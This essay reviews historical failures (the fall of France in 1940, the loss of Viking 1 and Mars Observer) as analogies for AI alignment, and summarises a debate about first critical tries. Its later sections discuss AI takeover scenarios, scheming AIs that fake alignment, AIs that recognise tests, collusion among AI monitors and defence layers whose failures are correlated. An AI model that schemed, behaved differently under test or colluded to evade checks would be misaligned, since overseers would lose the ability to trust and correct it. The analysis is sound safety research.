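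Yudkowsky replied that the problem was enough to lose France the war, and that the high command had argued it away when it turned up in the war games. Another reader suggested that the answer depended on what France wanted. If it partly wanted to avoid the slaughter of 1914–18, the plan achieved something, since France suffered less than half as many casualties in the second war as in the first. That is true, but few people in occupied France would have called the plan a success.

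Yudkowsky's reply is fair but incomplete. Whatever the forts were for, the French were wrong about the Ardennes, and that mistake contributed to their defeat. But most of the historians' evidence suggests that it was not enough by itself to defeat them. The Germans surprised an army that had already sent its reserve to Belgium and whose commanders could not give new orders quickly. If Gamelin had kept several good divisions behind Sedan, the same mistake might have lost him only a battle.

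A commenter called RedMan offered another explanation, that the Germans had better technology. Glider troops carrying a new kind of portable explosive captured the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael, which RedMan mistakenly describes as the hardest part of the line. Its fall opened the way into central Belgium, where the Allies already expected an attack. The capture shows how inventive the Germans were, but it does not explain the German breakthrough at Sedan.

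None of these corrections undermines Yudkowsky's main point. France could not fight the campaign again, and the French learned what was wrong with their plan too late to use the knowledge. Germany could not have fought it again either if its gamble had failed.

Yudkowsky's claim that the Maginot Line "failed under load" needs changing. The forts mostly held when the Germans attacked them. The French plan failed in parts that nobody could test properly in peacetime, such as how quickly headquarters would notice and respond to a breakthrough. This may be a better example for Yudkowsky than the one he gives, because it shows that people can build the visible, expensive part of a defence well and still lose.

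### Different causes, different lessons

Anyone who wants to learn from the fall of France has to decide which cause mattered most, because each one calls for a different remedy.

If the French lost because they had prepared for the previous war, the lesson is to distrust experience. Yudkowsky draws this lesson when he says that what the generals believed they had learned was part of the problem, and Doughty and Goya would support him. Yet the experience of 1914 also led the French to expect an attack through Belgium, which was the German plan until January 1940, after which the Germans changed it.

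A second explanation, which one commenter put in terms of control theory (the engineering of keeping a system on course), is that France misjudged both how fast the Germans would advance and how fast its own army would respond. Yudkowsky's figures suggest that the response was the bigger problem. He says the French expected an army to need at least three days to get through the Ardennes, and more probably a week. German infantry were across the Meuse on 13 May, three days after the invasion began, which was at the fast end of the French estimate but not outside it. A planner who accepts this explanation should plan a response that works even if the enemy moves as fast as the estimate allows.

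The missing reserve points to a different remedy, which is to keep something back for whatever the planners fail to foresee. After the war Gamelin told a commission of inquiry that he had wanted to hold four tank divisions around Châlons. "How was I to know it would get broken up?" he asked, adding that the French had no advance knowledge of where or how the Germans would attack. That uncertainty is the reason to keep a reserve, since a general who knew where the enemy would attack could put his troops there in advance. This lesson doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the Ardennes attack, and it gives little support to the idea that France should have built a longer wall.

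If May is right that the contest was close, the defeat is much weaker evidence about the quality of the French preparations, since a reasonable plan can lose to a lucky opponent. May's account also shifts the last chance to avoid disaster from 1929 to April 1940, when the French could have moved a few divisions if they had read their intelligence reports correctly. A project that allows only one final attempt may still give people many chances to correct their mistakes beforehand, some of them very late.

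### What one historical case can establish

The fall of France shows that money, professional planning and recent experience of the same enemy do not guarantee a country's safety, since France had all three and fell in six weeks. It also shows that a defence can fail as a whole even when its strongest part works. Both points hold whichever historian is right about the causes.

Writers cite the case because France fell, so it cannot show how often well-prepared defences fail. It also cannot show by itself which cause was decisive, because nobody can rerun May 1940 with a reserve at Sedan or with the original German plan. Historians have to bring in other evidence, as Judt does with the war of 1870, and defend the comparison.

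The French army had already drawn the wrong lesson from a single case. In August 1914 the Germans captured the Belgian forts around Liège in less than two weeks, using guns designed to destroy them. Devereaux describes how the French high command concluded that forts could not withstand a determined German attack, and removed most of the artillery from its own forts at Verdun. But French engineers had strengthened those forts with reinforced concrete, and they were tougher than the ones at Liège. When the Germans attacked Verdun in 1916, a small party walked into Fort Douaumont and surprised its defenders. Fort Vaux, which had only two 75mm guns left in its turret, held out until June. The French eventually recaptured both forts after bombarding them with enormous quantities of shells.

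## Viking 1, Mars Observer and spacecraft that were recovered

Engineers who investigate a lost spacecraft have some advantages over historians studying 1940. They know what commands controllers sent, and they can test copies of the parts. But they have no wreck to examine, and for Mars Observer they also had no data from the minutes in which it failed.

### How Viking 1 lost contact

The Viking 1 lander landed on Mars on 20 July 1976 for a 90-day mission. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data, and NASA hoped to keep it going until 1994. The most detailed account of its last months is Mudgway (1983), *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, a report by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that ran the mission.

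By 1982 one of the lander's two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the high-gain antenna, a dish with a narrow beam that had to follow Earth across the Martian sky. The lander's computer steered the dish using numbers stored in its memory, so communication in both directions now depended on those numbers.

The engineers worried about losing the remaining receiver, so in January 1982 they sent the lander a fallback program. If the lander received no signal from Earth for eight scheduled sessions, or about two months, it would start transmitting on its own. This protected the mission against a dead receiver but not against a badly aimed dish, because the lander would transmit through the same dish and aim it with the same numbers.

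Three of the lander's four batteries were also losing capacity. Battery failure had ended the Viking 2 lander's mission in 1980, according to JPL's *Viking Lander 2 Mission Concluded*. Engineers restored some capacity by draining the batteries deeply and recharging them, but in one case 80% of the gain disappeared within four months. In August 1982 a group of battery specialists recommended charging less often and draining the batteries to a set voltage rather than for a set time.

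On 19 November a ground station in Australia sent the commands for this change. The lander should have transmitted afterwards, but the station received nothing. The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, and tried to close it. About a week later they found the real cause. They had mistakenly written the new battery instructions into the part of the memory that held the numbers for pointing the dish, so the computer was now aiming it with battery settings.

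The team used an old simulation program to work out where those settings would point the dish. The dish was still moving on its regular schedule, but it would point at Earth only by chance, on particular days. The team also calculated that the dish could pick up a very strong signal from outside its main beam, so they transmitted at 80 kilowatts.

Regaining contact was harder because JPL had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically, so staff had to load each command by hand, which took two minutes. In early December they left a necessary 256-bit sequence out of three sets of commands, which made all three useless. They later wrote software to automate the work, and in one February session they sent 312 commands. They also tried driving the dish to the end of its travel, in case it had stuck and was no longer in the position the computer had recorded. In April 1983,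 JPL announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* that contact was probably lost for good, though engineers would listen once more on 5 May.

The bad update almost certainly overwrote the lander's memory, but the reason the rescue failed is less clear. The team calculated that some of its commands should have got through. The dish may have jammed, or the protective switch may have cut power to the computer. If so, the lander had a second fault, and the update may not fully explain why the loss was permanent.

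### Mars Observer's fourteen minutes of silence

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992, and it got close to Mars with only minor trouble. On the evening of 21 August 1993, California time, it began preparing to enter orbit. Its main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact and were stored in separate tanks. Before the engines could fire, helium from a third tank had to bring both up to working pressure. Small explosive charges would open the valves that let the helium through.

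The flight team worried that the shock from these charges might damage the radio amplifiers if they were running. The stored commands therefore turned the transmitter off for ten minutes, and the amplifiers needed another four minutes to warm up. The team had done this several times earlier in the flight, but this time the signal never came back.

NASA appointed a board under Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory to find out why Mars Observer went silent. The *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how the board eliminated most of about 60 possible failures. It dropped any that could not have silenced the spacecraft within 14 minutes, or could not have kept it silent. It also dropped random breakdowns, because one would have had to happen by coincidence during those 14 minutes. If a random fault had been equally likely at any moment of the 330-day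 flight, the chance of it falling in that period would have been about 1 in 34,000.

The board thought the following chain of events the most probable:

1. During the eleven-month flight, a gram or two of oxidiser seeped backwards through two one-way valves and condensed in cold tubing.
2. When the explosive charges opened the valves, helium swept this oxidiser into the line leading to the fuel tank.
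3. The oxidiser and fuel reacted, and the heat and pressure burst the titanium tube.
4. Helium and fuel sprayed out and set the spacecraft spinning, perhaps once every seven to twelve seconds.
5. The onboard computer detected the loss of control and switched to an emergency mode. As Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) explains, this interrupted the stored commands, so the transmitter stayed off.

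Some of these steps have better support than others. JPL tested valves of the same type and found that they leaked "a rather surprising amount" of oxidiser even when working properly. Computer simulations showed that a few tenths of a gram of oxidiser could burst the tube if it mixed thoroughly with the fuel. But an Air Force laboratory mixed the two chemicals in similar tubing twelve times, and ten of the tests produced no significant pressure pulse. One test bulged a steel tube, which implied a pressure of at least 11,000 pounds per square inch, roughly enough to burst the spacecraft's thinner titanium tubing. In the remaining test, the instruments may have been faulty. None of the tests reproduced weightlessness, which probably affects how the liquids mix.

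The board described its conclusion as "supported (but not proven)" and kept three other possible causes. A pressure regulator might have stuck open and burst a tank. One of the explosive charges might have shot out of its valve and hit the fuel tank, as charges of a similar design had done in European tests. Or the shock might have caused a short circuit in the power supply. When engineers opened a spare power unit, they found three of the ten power diodes in one section misaligned and touching or nearly touching the metal case.

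JPL's own inquiry added two more possibilities, the loss of both computers and the loss of both transmitters. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that the two boards reached the same general conclusions but weighted the hypotheses slightly differently.

Nobody has confirmed the cause since. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023), a retrospective written thirty years later, calls the leak a "best guess". The cause remains uncertain largely because the transmitter was deliberately switched off. The board thought that people would very likely know the cause if it had been left on. It also thought that engineers who could watch each step might have caught the problem in time, though they would have had to pause between steps because a signal took 19 minutes to reach Earth.

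### Checking the essay against the records

Yudkowsky's essay gets the outline of both losses right, but several details are wrong:

| | The essay | The records |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Viking 1 update | 11 November 1982 | 19 November 1982 |
| Where the lander's dish should have pointed | At the orbiter | At Earth |
| Mars Observer's approval and launch | October 1984 and September 1992 | Consistent with this |
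| What leaked in Mars Observer | Fuel and oxidiser | Mainly oxidiser |
| When Mars Observer failed | When its engine restarted | During pressurisation, about 68 hours before the engine was due to fire |
| What probably happened | An explosion | A burst line and a rapid spin, with an explosion as the worst case |

The lander's dish could not have been pointing at an orbiter in 1982, because controllers had switched off the last one in August 1980, according to Mudgway. JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* explains that the orbiter was about to run out of the gas that kept it facing the right way. The essay's figures of about $1 billion for the two Viking missions and $813 million for Mars Observer roughly match other published costs, although newspapers in 1993 often put Mars Observer closer to $1 billion. Coffey told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that Mars Observer was probably still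 in one piece but "essentially dead".

These mistakes barely affect Yudkowsky's argument, but his picture of a serious and carefully prepared team needs more correction. NASA's board found that the project had relied far too much on the past record of its hardware, software and procedures. JPL had chosen a design based on a military weather satellite and planned to make only small changes. The mission then grew more complicated and its cost doubled, but the managers kept the same approach and the same fixed-price contract. Nobody tested the whole pressurisation system after assembly, and the software team did not follow its development plan.

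The board also called the spacecraft "generally sound", so the project was hardly careless. But the engineering fell short in ways that people recognised at the time as bad practice. The loss is therefore weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests for the claim that the best engineering is not enough.

The same findings strengthen his point about distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in which people test something and those in which they use it. The one-way valves had a good record on satellites in Earth orbit, where the pressure lines stayed warm and helium flushed them regularly. Engineers took that record as evidence that the valves would work on the way to Mars, but the satellite flights had never tested them in lines that were cold and idle for eleven months, as they were on that trip.

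Experience from an earlier Mars mission may have contributed to the loss. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. When the launch went well and the spacecraft needed no large early course corrections, JPL postponed the step until just before arrival. On Viking, traces of fuel and oxidiser had formed salts that made a pressure regulator leak, and JPL's engineers wanted to leave less time for that to happen again. The precaution was sensible, but if the board's leading theory is right, the delay allowed oxidiser to collect in the wrong place for eleven months.

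Yudkowsky is right that no test on Earth would have reproduced the whole chain of events. But JPL found the leak itself in laboratory bench tests that lasted less than two weeks. Engineers could have run those tests before launch if someone had thought to ask whether the valves would hold for that long.

### Spacecraft that engineers saved

Engineers have also repaired spacecraft that nobody could reach. In 1975, while both Viking landers were on their way to Mars, the second lander's battery charger did not respond to a command. According to a NASA history on SolarViews, specialists spent several days running tests on a matching lander at a factory in Denver. They concluded that something inside the charger had failed, and they charged the batteries with the backup charger.

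The Galileo spacecraft had a more serious problem in April 1991, when its main antenna, which was meant to open like an umbrella, jammed partly open on the way to Jupiter. Engineers studied a spare antenna on the ground and tried to free the stuck ribs by turning the spacecraft towards and away from the Sun and by pulsing the antenna's motors, but the antenna never opened fully. Galileo also had a small antenna that worked without precise aiming, and the team had more than four years before the spacecraft reached Jupiter to write software that compressed the data. Galileo stored its observations on a tape recorder and sent them home slowly, at no more than 160 bits a second instead of the main antenna's 134,000. The mission still achieved about 70% of its scientific goals.

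Voyager 1, launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data in November 2023, when its signals took more than 22 hours to reach Earth. The fault was in the computer that packages data for transmission, and the spacecraft could still receive and carry out commands. In March 2024 engineers sent a command that made the faulty computer send back the contents of its memory. They compared this with a copy from before the fault and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed. No single free area of memory was large enough for all the affected code, so they divided it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. Voyager 1 began sending readable data on its condition again in April, and all four working science instruments were sending usable data by June.

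In all three rescues, engineers could still send commands and receive some response. The spacecraft could wait safely while they worked. They could use a second charger, a small antenna or free memory in place of the broken part. They also had a copy of the hardware or a record of the memory on the ground, which they could study without risking the spacecraft.

The Viking 1 team also had a simulation program and several months, and the lander's computer may well have been working, but they could not count on being able to communicate with it. The comparison suggests that the communication link matters most, but it rests on a few famous cases, and people remember these rescues because they succeeded.

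### When a repair channel fails

A repair method is useful only if the fault hasn't disabled it. Galileo's engineers could work around a jammed antenna because the spacecraft received their commands through another one. Viking 1's engineers could not correct the numbers that aimed its dish, because their commands had to arrive through that dish and the wrong numbers had pointed it away from Earth.

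The Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 probe to a similar mistake in 1988. Green reports in *Phobos 1 lost* that a typing error in one line of a routine command shut down the system that kept the probe steady. The probe tumbled and could no longer point its antenna at Earth, so controllers could not cancel the command.

Something similar may have happened during the search for Mars Observer. In September 1993, JPL tried to switch on a small separate radio beacon, which would have shown that the spacecraft was intact. Three radio telescopes detected no signal from it. The board's staff realised only while writing their report that the beacon could not work in the spacecraft's "safe mode". Controllers had already sent commands to put the spacecraft into that mode during an earlier rescue attempt. If the spacecraft received those commands, they would have prevented the beacon from working.

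A repair channel fails in this way when three conditions hold:

- People can fix the system only by sending something through the channel.
- The fault affects a part that the channel needs, either to receive a repair or to carry it out.
- No other route, including an automatic one, avoids that part.

Viking 1 had a second receiver when it landed, so it met the third condition only after years of wear. The engineers' automatic fallback did not help because it was designed for a dead receiver, the fault they expected, and still relied on the pointing numbers. A program that restored an old copy of those numbers after two months of silence might have saved the lander. So the problem is sometimes avoidable, but designers have to trace what each backup depends on, not just count the backups.

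Mars Observer probably failed for a different reason. If the fuel line burst, no message could have repaired it, and the damage would have been done before a warning reached Earth. Even a perfect repair channel is useless against a fault that destroys the system faster than people can respond. Yudkowsky discusses the two losses under separate headings, inaccessibility and novelty, and the records support this distinction. Neither loss shows whether people could correct an advanced AI system through a channel that its faults would leave intact.

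### What an accident inquiry can show

An inquiry can reconstruct how a single failure happened. The Viking 1 engineers could do this almost completely by comparing the commands they had sent with the layout of the lander's memory, but the Mars Observer board could only rank the possible causes.

That ranking also depended on the board's decision to favour faults that the pressurisation could have triggered, which was reasonable given the timing. But late in its work, the board learned that the rocket's first stage had run out of fuel early during launch and might have jolted the spacecraft. A pipe cracked by that jolt would have caused no trouble until helium entered it eleven months later. The board had no time to investigate this, so it asked NASA to.

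An inquiry into one loss cannot show how common its cause is, because inquiry boards do not examine spacecraft that arrive safely. After losing the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, NASA asked the board investigating the loss to write a second report drawing lessons from other failed missions and some successful ones, but that report does not give a failure rate either.

Hindsight also affects what investigators notice. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than people who did not know the result, even when he asked them to answer as if he had not told them.

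The Mars Observer board knew when the spacecraft had failed. Its six technical teams searched every major system for weaknesses and found dozens, from thin insulation to poorly documented software. The board said it could find "no direct linkage" between the project's organisational problems and the loss. An equally thorough search of a successful spacecraft would probably find many faults too, so the number of faults does little to explain why Mars Observer failed.

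This objection applies less to the bench tests on the valves, because the tests measured a leak that would have been there even if the mission had succeeded. The engineers still relied on hindsight to decide where to look. Before launch, the valves were one of thousands of possible sources of trouble, and they had a good record in orbit.

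## The dispute over whether these cases carry over to AI

People who agreed on why France fell and why the two spacecraft went silent would still disagree about what those losses mean for AI. This disagreement predates the essay on irretrievability. In *AGI Ruin* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky (2022) argued that developers have to get alignment (giving an AI the aims they intend) right on the "first critical try". He accepted that they could first gather plenty of information from weaker systems, but said they could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

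Yudkowsky took one example from AI research. For decades, most neural networks relied on sigmoids, complicated functions that pass training signals badly through many layers. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. He expects people to face superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids, because they won't have had decades to find the simple methods that work.

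### How much weaker systems can teach

Several researchers replied that people will learn a lot from weaker AIs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected some of their replies in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures, which Christiano rejects. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Carlsmith likewise expects people to learn from takeover attempts that they catch.

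Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research made a more general objection. He argued that anyone who says a safety measure has to work in conditions where nobody can test it must also explain what is different about those conditions and why the difference matters.

Yudkowsky answers that people can learn a lot and still not learn enough, as the Mars Observer team did. One commenter compared the critics to someone who, when asked whether the month's painting sales will cover the rent, answers that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter reread the 2022 text and found the critics mostly fair to it. Yudkowsky did allow for gathering information in that text, but elsewhere in it he was extremely negative about its value.

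In an earlier exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers have already seen early versions of twelve of them. They imagine six more and test for those, and the last six take them by surprise. Because of these surprises, a third of their safety measures fail, and in Yudkowsky's telling everyone then dies. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect so many changes at that point, since machine learning does not normally progress in such jumps. The conclusion also assumes that every measure has to work. Another participant pointed out that if any one of several monitors can raise the alarm, the two thirds that still work may be enough.

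Marks later restated the disagreement in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In Marks's account, each level of AI capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and work with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. Marks expects to disagree with Yudkowsky about how large it is, and says the essay does not help settle that question.

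I think Marks is right about this, and a suggestion from another commenter helps to show why.

People disagree both about how closely tests on weaker AIs will resemble the critical try and about how much a given degree of resemblance improves the chance of success. History could help answer the second question if someone gathered many one-shot projects, rated how new each was and recorded which succeeded. Three failures are not enough to answer it, and no amount of data on spacecraft can establish how closely a weaker AI resembles a superintelligence.

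Yudkowsky argues that the resemblance is poor because the step to a superintelligence that could kill everyone must change far more than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. That is plausible, but the number of changes does not reliably predict the outcome. A single change, from warm pressure lines to cold and idle ones, may have destroyed Mars Observer, while the moon landing succeeded despite a great many changes.

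Weaker AIs could also help in a way that no earlier probe helped NASA, by doing some of the research. Marks counts this among the main reasons for hope. Yudkowsky mocks the idea with a French plan to kidnap a German infant and ask him how to defeat Germany, at an age when he knows enough to answer but is too young to lie. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, complained in the comments that pessimists had written surprisingly little about automated alignment research, and listed the objections they might raise:

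- AI may speed up work on making AI more powerful long before it can do much for alignment.
- Only an AI that is already well aligned and very intelligent may be able to do the work.
- The useful results may arrive only after the AIs have become strong enough to take over.

None of these objections depends on a spacecraft or a fort, so the historical cases do little to settle this part of the dispute.

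### What counts as one try

A commenter named Matthew objected that "one-shot" adds nothing to "irreversible", because extinction is irreversible whatever causes it, which makes every extinction threat one-shot. He also doubted that anyone could say what counts as a first try. If deflecting a small asteroid counts as an earlier try at deflecting a large one, he argued, then surviving the language model GPT-2 in 2019 could equally count as the first try at surviving AI.

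Another commenter replied that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. By this definition, an approaching asteroid mostly sets a time limit, because people can send a second mission if the first one misses and enough time remains. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived, when it would be too late to build another. Launching a superintelligence is critical because a hostile one could stop people from launching any more.

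This definition gives the word a distinct meaning, but Yudkowsky uses it more broadly. One reader noted that people can practise deflecting asteroids, and asked whether Yudkowsky set superintelligence apart because earlier evidence about it would be of very little use. Yudkowsky said no. He answered that the Maginot Line differs from police work because the country falls if the line fails, not because war changes much faster than crime. Matthew is therefore largely right about Yudkowsky's use of the word. Showing that failure is likely requires a further argument about distribution shift or the difficulty of the problem.

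In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. AIs could have one in four ways:

- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- **Coordination:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and its members are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
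- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they sought power over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any one AI from gaining a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But they might need other superintelligent AIs to do this, for example to guard computer networks or supervise work that no human understands, and those AIs might then be able to take over together. People could try to cut off the AIs' means of coordinating, but a war or natural disaster could still make seizing power attractive to many of them at once. It is easier to guard against AIs that try to seize power at different times, because people have more time to deal with one before the next acts.

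The critical try may also have no clear date. NASA knew when it would launch Mars Observer, but Carlsmith thinks an AI's chance of a successful takeover might rise gradually from one system to the next.

### How the risk adds up over several tries

Kokotajlo expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI would help to build the next, and a misaligned generation could pass its aims on. If people faced only one such try, with the usual optimism of people judging their own projects, Kokotajlo would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. Two tries are enough to bring the chance of failure above half, provided they are independent:

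1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%

Independence matters a great deal here. If a single unknown fact decides both tries, either both fail or neither does, so the chance of at least one failure is only one third, the same as for each try alone. The table below adds an intermediate case, with a 50% chance that one shared cause decides every try and a 50% chance that the tries are independent.

| Number of tries | Independent | Half shared | Entirely shared |
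|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 87% | 60% | 33% |

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect some of the risk to be shared across tries. Developers may not know whether an AI is scheming, that is, pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. If ordinary training doesn't produce schemers, many tries would be safe for that same reason, however clumsily developers carried them out. Surviving the first try would therefore be some evidence that the second will be safe too. In the half-shared case, surviving the first cuts the chance of failing the second from one third to one sixth.

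A shared cause lowers the total risk only if the risk of each try stays the same. Kokotajlo also lists shared causes that would raise the risk of each try, including secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between companies. Given these, Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure under current plans at 80% or 90%, and the overall chance of disaster somewhat lower, since governments might agree on rules that slow the race. These are informal judgements that Kokotajlo did not derive from the historical cases.

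Another commenter asked what would happen if the tries never stopped. Suppose they are independent and their chances of failure are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first nine is only 1/10, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chances of failure are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving every try never falls below 1/2. The chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero only if the chances of failure add up to a finite number. Kokotajlo expects the series to end when some generation of AI finds a reliable way to align its successors. Yudkowsky agrees that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could do this easily, but thinks that a data centre full of AIs as clever as human geniuses might not be capable enough.

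### An opponent that recognises a test

A spacecraft does not behave differently because engineers are watching it. Kokotajlo considers this a huge difference from AI, and describes a space capsule whose software contains a variable, "is_test", that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code well enough to see how. An AI with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it may be undergoing a test, could put developers in a similar position. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

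An AI's aims could also change without the AI having planned to deceive anyone. Kokotajlo imagines a large group of AI copies making discoveries every hour and debating strategy and philosophy until they adopt new aims. This is closer to the failure of Mars Observer, whose valves probably leaked over a long flight, under conditions that no short test had reproduced.

The war of 1940 is a better comparison for deliberate opposition, since Germany changed its plan after the Belgians learned of it. But one commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and Germany won. When two sides fight and one of them wins, having a single try cannot by itself make failure likely. A second commenter added that a single contest brings the odds closer to even than a series would. A player who wins 60% of individual games wins a best-of-five match about 68% of the time.

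One person asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one try. Some commenters thought it might have many, because it could try something else if an engineered disease failed to spread and nobody noticed, or because copies of it might already have escaped. One put the number between ten and a thousand. Others compared a superintelligence to an adult who plays chess against a baby and hardly needs a second game. The person who had asked replied that chess players can practise the real game, whereas the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people react to a takeover attempt.

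People would not necessarily benefit from a failed attempt, either, because an AI could do irreparable harm without gaining control. The same commenter worried that companies might treat a series of clumsy attempts as ordinary security problems, while later AIs learned from the mistakes. So how many tries each side gets depends partly on whether people notice the failures and how they respond, which the record of a single campaign cannot show.

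A more basic difference from 1940 is that the French knew they had an enemy, whereas people disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be one. The fall of France illustrates what a capable opponent can do, but it gives no reason to think that training will create one. One commenter argued that alignment is one-shot if failures usually produce schemers, but that if failures produce AIs that game their instructions or make erratic mistakes, people may survive and correct them. Shlegeris also thinks it is much less alarming for AIs to approach real power if developers can be confident that the AIs are not working against them.

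### Speed and correction

The commenter who explained the fall of France in terms of control theory proposed applying that theory to the whole dispute and dropping the word "one-shot". In these terms, a system becomes unrecoverable when it goes off course faster than its controller can bring it back. Viking 1's controllers suddenly lost all ability to correct it, and Mars Observer's controllers could not see the problem building up. With AI, people might misjudge how fast the system is going off course and how fast they can correct it, as the French did, and the AI might also hide its course or interfere with the controls.

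The safety margin depends on how fast an error grows and how fast people can respond. Suppose people can no longer undo an error once it has grown a hundredfold since they first noticed it. They have about 66 days to respond if it doubles every ten days, but less than a week if it doubles every day. A response that takes a month would work in the first case but not in the second, even though the error grows continuously in both.

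This is why Yudkowsky says that gradual change does not guarantee safety. German battalions also crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its forts before the next one arrived. A reader replied that AI might develop slowly enough for people to intervene partway, perhaps with a worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems. Whether they could do that depends on how quickly governments act as well as how quickly AI improves.

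Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from control theory. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Millidge argues that developers should keep measuring and adjusting an AI's aims as it learns, rather than rely on setting them very well at the start, and that control theory already has tools for designing and checking systems that do this. The proposal makes a perfect start less important, but people still need measurements they can trust and corrections that take effect. Controllers could no longer correct Viking 1 after a routine correction misdirected its antenna.

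Slow progress may not help much even when people have plenty of time between steps. The commenter who pointed out that Germany had won gave the example of a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, and so on, does not make the full-sized bomb any safer.

If the atmosphere ignites above some unknown threshold of power, the total risk is the chance that the threshold lies below the power of the full-sized bomb. Building up to full power over ten tests, in equal steps, doesn't change that chance. If the threshold is at 35% of full power, everyone dies in the fourth test, at 40%, instead of in the full-power test.

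Smaller steps help only if something visibly goes wrong before the threshold, or if the tests improve a theory that predicts where the threshold is. Marks's point about clumsy deception would meet the first condition, since catching a weak AI lying gives a warning that a small bomb does not. Optimists therefore need to name the warning they expect, and pessimists need a reason to think it will not appear or that people will ignore it.

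### Defences that fail together

Developers may not need any particular method to work if several methods protect against the same failure. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of protection against extinction risks in general: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether methods of aligning AI provide separate layers.

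They start with ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent and any one technique is enough for safety, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%. Even a little overlap makes a large difference. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, and their other failures are independent, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred million times the risk with full independence.

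Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques all involve training an AI on feedback, which comes from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- a very large or sudden increase in capability
- deception that appears early in training
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad task causes bad behaviour much more widely
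- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to carry out
- aims that seem right in training but lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but fails if the AIs collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. This does not depend on a second AI, but an AI that learned to deceive early might fool it. Together, the two techniques cover almost all of the seven conditions, but both are vulnerable to aims that carry over badly from training. So is every other technique in the comparison except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Companies may be unwilling to build it because it would probably be less capable than its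 rivals.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged each entry by argument rather than measuring how often techniques fail together, and their text and table do not always agree. For instance, the table lists one technique, iterated amplification, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might catch failures that training misses. They make a good case that developers should look for shared weaknesses, but their analysis cannot establish how much protection the layers give.

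Viking 1 had the same problem on a small scale, because its fallback program relied on the antenna settings that the update destroyed. With AI, the layers may include other AIs that could decide to cooperate with the one they are guarding. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would negotiate a deal among themselves that left humans out. Wagner is more hopeful about combining many weaker AIs, since organisations such as the Apollo programme achieved things that no single engineer could. But Wagner also suggests that such a system might prevent small failures and make people confident, until a cleverer AI got round all the checks at once.

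### Where the cases resemble AI and where they differ

The table includes successful cases and the hypothetical nuclear test as well as the three failures in Yudkowsky's essay.

| Source case | What it shares with advanced AI | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | A mistaken correction can disable the means of making further corrections | The lander could not resist repair or copy itself, and its loss harmed nobody |
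| Mars Observer | Tests can miss a fault that appears only in real use | Engineers understood the physics, the probe could not recognise a test, and NASA could build another |
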